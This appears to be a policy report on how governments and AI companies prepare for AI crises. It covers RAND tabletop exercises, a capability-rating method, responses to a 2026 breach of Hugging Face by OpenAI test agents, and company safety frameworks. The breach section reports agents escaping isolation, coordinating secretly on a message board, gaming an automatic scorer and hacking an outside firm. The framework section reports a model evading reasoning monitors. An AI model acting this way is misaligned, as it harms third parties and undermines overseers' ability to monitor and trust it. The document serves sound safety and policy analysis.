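RAND asked players in the 17 European games what Europe would need in order to cope with harmful effects of AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture from three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's maker could no longer solve the problem.

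The officials had no agreed definition of a national AI crisis and spent time debating whether they were in one. This is modest evidence for setting triggers in advance. Sarma and colleagues oppose triggers that set off a fixed response, but a trigger that only settles who is in charge would have avoided that debate and still let the officials choose their response.

The seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* begin with a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs. The campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They thought the campaign worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were especially convincing. State and local officials might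 face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

Two smaller sets of games have their own reports. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have built it already and asks for government support. The players could not check either claim.

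### What the players expected of companies

In almost every scenario, the government depended on AI companies for information or expertise. In the Robot Insurgency games, players noted that most people who understand advanced AI work for private firms, so officials might need a standing partnership with these firms to analyse a hostile model quickly. Officials would also need manufacturers, including those abroad, to switch off their robots and vehicles, and network owners to report what the agents were doing.

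But the same companies may be part of the problem. The European officials had to rely on FlowGPT's developer to tell them how dangerous its model was, and the developer had a strong incentive to play the danger down. Acting against the firm also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the economic games, players feared that a few AI firms could grow powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process. RAND's recommendations include playbooks for dealing with such firms, with measures ranging from sharing information to taking emergency control.

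Governments can reduce this dependence while they still have something to offer. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. A government that secures the right to inspect a model in a supply contract does not have to negotiate for it during a crisis. Players in the Two Moonshots games considered giving companies investment, easier energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. Any of these offers would be a good opportunity to ask for inspection rights in return.

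Civil society had a smaller and vaguer role. Business and civil society leaders took part in the economic games, and players facing the rogue agents wanted to coordinate with civil society on a large scale. The recommendations for the influence campaign mention community resilience and teaching people about AI. But the reports mostly treat the public as an audience to calm or inform, and they name few tasks for unions, charities or local groups.

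### An older game with similar findings

Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, is older than RAND's series. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game over four years. Players in RAND's series advise one government during one crisis, while those in Intelligence Rising explore how AI development and the rivalry around it unfold. Intelligence Rising is therefore more like Tsunami, a separate RAND game about relations between states, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025).

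Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI races are destabilising, that preventing catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation, and that companies' interests are hard to align with national ones. RAND's players faced the same difficulties. In the economic games, they saw that speeding up AI adoption to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while the United States could lose its position if it slowed down. They found no way to avoid both risks.

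This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the conclusions about Intelligence Rising come from interviews with its three senior facilitators, who were recalling games they had run themselves. A game about a race also tends to produce findings about races. In the Two Moonshots games, all the players had the same briefing, but their choices depended heavily on what they already believed. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

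### What a game cannot show

RAND selects its players, and their experience varies. Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former officials among the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency games, and the other 33 were analysts. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Only one group was made up entirely of people who had worked in government, so the findings are mostly about how analysts think officials should react. The real reactions to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 are better evidence of what governments do.

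The designers also invent the events and decide what is possible. Players can't discover that rogue agents would be unable to take over a factory, because the briefing tells them it has happened. The players' choices don't affect the plot either, since RAND writes both turns in advance. If a group shuts down every data centre in the first turn, the agents still spread in the second. The games can therefore show that players would want to shut down data centres, but not whether doing so would help.

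Players also do not have to pay for anything, so a group choosing among secure communications, backup power and a new AI laboratory will probably ask for all three. Facilitators could learn more by giving each group a fixed budget.

Smith and colleagues plan to offer some future players a tool that the first groups lacked, such as one that traces the attack quickly. If RAND chose at random which groups received the tool, it could measure whether the tool changes players' decisions. Testing whether anyone can build such a tool requires engineers and real networks.

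### Rating capabilities instead of predicting crises

The wish lists from these games contain far more than any government can afford. Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing among the items with two older methods. Capability-based planning, which American defence and homeland security planners use, starts from what a government must be able to do rather than from one expected threat. Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, tests options against many possible futures to find those that work reasonably well across them. Planners repeat the test when agreed signs show that conditions have changed.

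People can often say what a crisis would require without knowing how likely it is, and the approach relies on this. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the model down.

Mengesha and colleagues examine four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. In each class they make three two-way distinctions. For biology, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether that person is authorised to use the AI, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. Three such distinctions give

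**2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios per class, and 4 × 8 = 32 in all**

although the paper elsewhere counts 28 or 29. Covering every combination prevents planners from filling the list with the threat they happen to be worried about. In the mid-2000s the US government derived a list of necessary capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues have a bias of their own, which they declare: when several scenarios fit one combination, they keep the more severe.

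A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing AI systems in use. For each scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions.

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

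They then score the capability from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on externalities, which are the harm that using it does to others. For effectiveness, 1 means the outcome would be the same as doing nothing, and 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis. For externalities, 1 means using the capability takes only money and effort, and 3 means the harm lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

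The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm:

**no-regret score = scenarios where the capability is applicable, effectiveness is at least 2 and externalities are at most 2 ÷ all scenarios**

The following example, with invented scenarios and ratings, applies the rule to a legal power to make companies cut off an AI system.

| Scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Externalities | Counts? |
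|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents spread through one company's cloud | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Criminals attack banks with a model that hospitals also rely on | Yes | 3 | 3 | No |
| Criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers | Yes | 1 | 1 | No |
| A laboratory accident releases a virus designed with AI | No | – | – | No |

The power counts in one of four scenarios, so its score is 25 percent. In the second, it would stop the attack but deprive patients of care, so the externalities are too high. In the third, there is no company to give the order to.

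Suppose that naming a lead agency in advance applies in all four scenarios, with an effectiveness of 2 and externalities of 1. It would score 100 percent. Under a stricter rule that counts only an effectiveness of 3, its score would fall to zero, while the power to cut off AI systems would still score 25 percent. A government that followed only the no-regret rule might therefore coordinate very well but lack the power to cut off AI systems.

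The rule's name is also too strong. Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but its score includes no penalty for scenarios in which using it does severe harm. A government that acquires the power in the example could still use it in the second scenario.

### What the pilot found

So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and its own members did the rating. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative and present the pilot mainly as a demonstration of the method.

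Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The strict rule was the exception, as it was in the invented example. Under that rule, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, while containing AI systems in use scored highest, at 0.32. If more raters confirm that most rules produce a similar order, a government could start with the capabilities at the top of the list before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept.

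That stability may be partly due to how the team describes capabilities. "International joint action" covers so many activities that it applies in almost any scenario, while a narrow capability, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would apply in only a few. Broad labels will therefore score well under most rules, regardless of their practical value.

The raters judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biology (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing institutions can help. One loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared 11 might still fail.

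This matters for laws and company policies that assume a capable government. California has required large AI developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, but a report is useful only if the agency that receives it can investigate the incident and respond. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar point about if-then commitments, which specify what the company will do but not what the government will do.

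RAND's players also thought the government could not improvise a response to rogue AI, but the two results are not independent, because Mengesha and colleagues took some of the capabilities they tested from earlier work on emergency planning. That work included a RAND paper on loss of control by two of the researchers behind the Robot Insurgency games.

Rating the whole list would take a great deal of expert time. With 65 capabilities, 28 scenarios and five ratings for each pair, one person would have to make up to

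**65 × 28 × 5 = 9,100 judgements**

The team proposes dividing the work among many experts, with some overlap to check whether they agree. It has also tried language models as raters, but says their ratings must first be compared with those of experts.

### Whether to rank risks by likelihood

Most governments prepare for the risks they consider most likely and most damaging. Mengesha and colleagues think this fails for advanced AI, and their main example is Britain's national risk register. An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020, and officials prepared for one. COVID-19 spread through people without symptoms, which the plans did not anticipate, and the response was ineffective. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

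They add that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The register treats AI as a chronic, slowly developing problem, not a possible emergency. British plans could therefore omit a sudden loss of control simply because it is new and nobody can estimate its likelihood.

The influenza example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw from it. The register correctly ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks Britain faced, but planners made the mistake of preparing for only one version of it. If they had kept the ranking but tested their plans against several viruses, including one that spreads without symptoms, they might have seen the need for mass testing. Likewise, the two-year limit is a fault in how officials apply likelihoods, and they could extend it without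 giving up the ranking.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out likelihoods also implicitly weights their scenarios, as it does GO-Science's. Their set fits GO-Science's Take-Off world much better than its Slow Burn world, so the set favours the government capabilities needed for very advanced AI.

In the invented example, the power to cut off an AI system scores 25 percent with equal weights. If ministers give the first scenario a 70 percent chance and the other three 10 percent each, the score rises to 70 percent. If they give the 70 percent to the laboratory accident instead, it falls to 10 percent. But the lead agency scores 100 percent whatever weights they choose, so they can appoint one without agreeing on a forecast.

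Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps. Governments should decide now which institution leads in each class of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and regulators in allied countries. According to a Chatham House study they cite, governments built such networks only during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. The likelihood of a crisis matters more when deciding on expensive measures, such as a state laboratory that could analyse a hostile AI model within days.

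## How governments reacted to the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The breach did far less harm than the crises in RAND's games, but it was a real event that officials had to respond to. The US government had the most direct power to act because OpenAI is an American company. Its response tests three common assumptions: that a visible incident brings strict rules, that rivalry with China prevents such rules, and that governments take control of the leading companies.

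### From the first warnings to disclosure

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training research models it did not plan to release. OpenAI had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions.

- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission.
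- **4 July:** the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed some gaps and testing resumed, but the leaders in charge did not realise that the agents had been communicating.
- **8 July:** agents set up a new message board during a test of their hacking skills.
- **11 July:** they got into Hugging Face's servers, and over the next few days they obtained some private data.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
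- **19 to 21 July:** a security alert led OpenAI to the agents. It linked them to Hugging Face on the second day and told the public on the third.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

For five days, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency had lacked the same information. In the real case, the developer responsible provided it. A government can't count on that if the developer is hostile or the developer's alarms fail.

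### What the outside investigators could establish

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent at OpenAI. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) gives their main findings. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to work separately, used the message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

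OpenAI also found that most of the agents didn't need to cheat. They already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they had read about a stricter version of the test and thought they needed more. In GO-Science's Take-Off and *AI 2027*, by contrast, an AI hides lasting goals of its own. The breach shows that an AI can attack an outside company without such goals, because it is trying too hard to pass a test.

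The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed with the company to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own investigation. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been sending messages since May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account to judge whether the company took reasonable care, which is the most important question for a regulator.

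METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that a full investigation would need to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR's team had six days. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

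### The White House chooses self-policing

The Trump administration had started to pay more attention to the risks of advanced AI before the breach. On 2 June, the president signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for this voluntary review, but the final order allowed only 30. A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two directives together as a turn towards caution, after an early period when the administration left developers largely unrestricted.

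The June order would probably not have prevented the breach even if every company had complied. It set up a review of models before public release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. A government that wants to catch this kind of accident has to look at what companies do with their models during training and testing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, comes closer to that. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. They also promise an internal team to check that these controls work, an external auditor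 and board oversight.

The wording suggests that the breach influenced the accord, since unintended access is what went wrong in July. But it does not show that the breach caused the accord, which came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when other concerns about AI were also growing. An internal team might not have helped in July, because people at OpenAI had already seen the warning signs and what they knew did not reach the leaders who needed it.

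Nobody can enforce the accord in court. President Trump described it as self-policing, and Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep a self-regulatory system. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice-President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. On the day of the signing, the president also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new name does not change what companies may do, and it is not evidence that anyone has built superintelligence as researchers use the term.

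On 4 October, the president announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official among the vice-chairs. The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the possible harm from too much regulation, so it should report in the first half of February 2027.

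Its reported charter includes a question that follows from the breach: whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. A federal requirement would follow California's. At its first meeting, the force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState.

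Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, and cites how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But unlike the task force, both bodies can punish a firm that refuses to cooperate. Two House Democrats made similar complaints. Lori Trahan said the plan lacked authorisation from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or merely serve as publicity.

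On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on several deadlines for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, the controls must meet minimum standards. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines let outsiders check whether the companies keep their promises on time, which the original page did not.

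### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) explains that these majorities let them investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block nominees. Some Democrats have already said they will use those powers on AI companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas.

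Subpoenas could matter more than new laws at first. A congressional committee can order a company to hand over documents, including those METR and Redwood never asked for because of limits they had agreed with OpenAI. A new law needs the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and he opposes rules he thinks would slow American companies down.

The outgoing Congress had only five working weeks left after the election, according to The News International's *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy*. The annual defence bill was the most likely place for a binding measure in that time. One proposal would make suppliers list the AI components in products they sell to the Defense Department. Such a list would help the military find out what it depends on but would do little to stop an accident inside a developer's laboratory.

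How much AI contributed to the result is uncertain. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* attributes the growing concern to a series of AI-enabled hacks and anger about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to data centres helped decide important races. The breach may have added to this concern, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes. People can also think AI is harmful without caring much about the issue, and as late as August the AI Futures Project had found no increase in how much the public cares.

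The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that voters mostly had a say on data centres and not on AI itself. Opponents of data centres won nearly all of the 41 local measures held across ten states, but 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may have no opinion on whether an auditor should inspect unreleased models.

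Campaign groups funded by the AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Public First, which supports stricter rules and received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules and received money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Comparing these success rates of 59 and 85 percent means little because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats.

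The people who won may matter more than the totals. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote one of the most sweeping state laws on AI, will sit in the House. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, though Public First spent $15 million in his support. Congress will have members who know how to draft such a law, but members will also have seen that writing one can attract well-funded opposition.

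### Talks with China during a chip dispute

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out its aims, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel for serious incidents.

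That channel is almost exactly what RAND's players wished they had, and it could be useful if something like July happened again, when the public did not know for five days who the attacker was. But the summit's public results were much vaguer.

After meeting Xi Jinping on 19 November, Trump announced that they would set "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that both sides agree neither should launch a major military operation without a person involved. That agreement would not have affected the July breach, which had nothing to do with the military,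 and neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's government threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes the new limits to divisions within the US administration, which had become more visible after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the reports links the limits to the Hugging Face breach.

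### Binding acts and the breach's part in them

The acts that came closest to addressing the breach were voluntary, while the binding ones had other causes or came first.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Binding on companies? | Did the breach cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California's duty to report serious incidents takes effect | Yes | No, it came first |
| 2 June | Order on early access to models | No | No, it came first |
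| Late September | US-China dialogue | No | Unclear |
| 29 September | White House accord | No | Probably in part |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No, but it may recommend rules | Probably in part |
| 16 November | Tighter limits on chips for China | Yes | No sign of it |
| 19 November | Promise of joint guardrails with China | No | Unclear |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | No | Only through the accord |

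The June order shows that Washington was already moving towards voluntary oversight before the breach, so a planner who credited the breach with all the government activity on AI after July would overstate its effect. The breach may have made the commitments broader, but it did not change the kind of policy the administration preferred.

### Did a visible incident bring strict rules?

The breach had not led to binding federal rules by early December, when officials were still setting dates for the voluntary accord. How much this should change a planner's view depends on how soon they expected rules.

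Suppose an analyst had given a 50 percent chance to the idea that an incident of this size leads to strict federal rules. If it were true, the analyst would have expected to see those rules within four months with a probability of 0.6, and otherwise with a probability of 0.1. When four months pass without them, the new probability is

**(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31 percent**

But Congress often needs a year or more to pass a law. If the analyst had given rules within four months a probability of only 0.2, the result would be 47 percent, hardly any change. These numbers are invented, but the 0.2 estimate is closer to how Congress works, so the record so far is weak evidence against the assumption. If Congress has still passed nothing by the end of 2027, after a year of Democratic control, that will be much stronger evidence.

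The breach was also mild. OpenAI says it did not affect its products or customers' data, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. Most voters have never used Hugging Face. When technology outages spread in the United States that autumn, the president replaced the White House's cyber director, which suggests that officials respond faster to failures people notice. An attack that killed people or shut down hospitals might bring strict regulation within days, and nothing that happened after July rules this out.

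The breach shows how governments could lack information in a larger crisis. OpenAI took eight days after the break-in to notice suspicious activity, its staff didn't pass on what they knew, and outside investigators worked within limits the company had agreed to. A bigger attack would make each of these problems worse, because officials would have to act before the investigation was over.

One of the METR and Redwood investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. If that is right, planners shouldn't assume that a series of increasingly serious incidents will push governments towards strict rules in time.

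### Did rivalry with China block cooperation?

The rivalry has made domestic rules harder to pass. The president has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China lead. But he agreed to discuss guardrails with Xi in the same week that his government tightened the chip limits. Bessent denied any contradiction, saying that keeping people in charge of military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

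Rivals can therefore compete over chips while they talk about accidents, and a scenario in which competition rules out any contact is too simple. The talks are much weaker evidence that rivals can agree to give up an advantage, because both governments can promise to keep people involved in military decisions without losing one. An agreement to slow down training or let foreign inspectors into data centres would be stronger evidence.

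### Did the state take over the companies?

In *AI 2027* and in GO-Science's Take-Off, the American government works ever more closely with the leading companies as AI becomes more important to national security. There are some signs of this. An intelligence chief leads the new task force, and the government asked for early access to models in the June order. But the government has left the companies to run their own safety work and choose their own auditors.

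The US government has been much firmer about hardware. It decides which chips American firms may sell to China, and in November the president said he would penalise companies that try to build data centres abroad. Planners who watch only for nationalisation would miss this form of control over the industry, although it affects where computers go rather than how companies train and test the models that run on them.

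AI companies have also influenced the government. People at OpenAI and Anthropic helped to fund the two campaign groups, which helped elect lawmakers who will write the next rules. A scenario in which companies shape government policy fits the events of 2026 at least as well as one in which the government takes over the companies. That could change quickly in an emergency, since a president with no working law on AI might use whatever powers he has.

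### Political signs to watch

Several political events of early 2027 will make headlines but reveal little, because they are likely in almost any scenario. Companies will probably hire auditors by the deadline, since missing it would embarrass them and save little money. Democrats will almost certainly hold hearings. For each of these signs, planners need a stricter version that would be unlikely unless governments were taking AI more seriously.

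| Sign | Likely in most scenarios | Stronger evidence of change |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | The six companies hire auditors | A law requires audits, or a company delays a model because of one |
| Incident reports | The task force recommends a duty to report | Congress passes the duty with penalties for silence |
| Emergency powers | Officials ask companies for help | A law names who can order a shutdown, and under what conditions |
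| State evaluators | Advisers write studies of AI risk | A budget pays for permanent staff who can inspect unreleased models |
| US-China contacts | Leaders promise more talks | Officials test the incident channel regularly or use it in a real case |

Compulsory audits and well-funded evaluators would make Augmented Growth, the safest of GO-Science's scenarios, somewhat more likely. A law granting emergency powers is harder to interpret, and analysts would need to read its text before deciding which scenario it supports. A narrow law with clear conditions would be a sign of preparation, but a sweeping one that lets the president direct AI companies would also fit a race like the one in *AI 2027*.

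Funding for state evaluators may be the most useful of these signs because it is hard to fake. A government can announce a task force in a day, but it takes months to hire people who could investigate what METR and Redwood had to leave out. If the task force's February report proposes a duty to report incidents, planners should check whether it also proposes a budget for investigating them.

The trade truce between the US and China is due to end in January. If it collapses but the two countries' talks on AI incidents continue, both governments probably find them useful in themselves. If China suspends the talks in response to the chip limits, planners should not count on this channel in a crisis, when relations would probably be worse.

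## Company safety thresholds and the pauses of 2026

The US government has left AI companies to run most of their own safety work, so a lot depends on rules the companies wrote for themselves. Several developers publish these rules as safety frameworks, which consist mostly of if-then commitments. In each commitment, the company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises a particular safeguard if a model has it. In 2026, an OpenAI model reached the top level of the company's framework for the first time, Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise, and both companies paused some of their work.

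### A framework as a scenario plan

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if the company can measure it and describe how it would cause harm. The harm must also be severe, impossible without advanced AI, and too sudden or lasting to remedy. The three capabilities that meet these conditions are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself.

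Each capability has two thresholds. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a danger with no precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The table gives the thresholds for hacking.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promises |
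|---|---|---|
| High | Run whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful security flaws automatically | Secure the model, prevent misuse before release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

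This is a scenario plan with a trigger and a response agreed in advance. But OpenAI sets the trigger, decides whether a model has reached it, and judges whether the response is good enough. An internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The promised halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies the safeguards. This gives a company a reason to prepare early, but a company in a hurry could end the halt by specifying weak safeguards.

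Thresholds also differ between companies. For AI that improves AI, one of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A near-doubling of pace like the one METR found at Anthropic would fall far short of that.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability for hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, and it guarded against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening its use with software, and checking for abuse afterwards.

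By April, developers were limiting who could use their most capable hacking models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave different groups different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, while Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from the public. In June the US Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release after weeks of government testing. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, this was the first time a major American developer had released a leading model on the government's timetable.

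On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls but continued other work on the model. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the model's encryption, and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent.

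OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. In expert tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web file. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced hacking skills, with more defenders to follow.

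OpenAI's own tests suggest that the extra safeguards helped. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests when OpenAI switched off its usual protections, while Astra never did.

However, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour became a less reliable safeguard at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If better models are also harder to monitor, a framework that commits a company to more monitoring as models improve will give less protection than it seems to.

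### A danger the framework had named

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, so the Critical threshold could not have prevented it. But the 2025 framework had warned, under its High threshold, that a model that could work alone for long periods might get around the company's isolation and monitoring. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools.

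OpenAI had anticipated roughly the right scenario but had not put the safeguard everywhere it was needed. Outsiders who read a company's framework can easily miss this kind of failure, because it lists the safeguards the company promises but not where they are in place.

OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

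By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures depend less on identifying the right capability in advance, so they are more useful against surprises.

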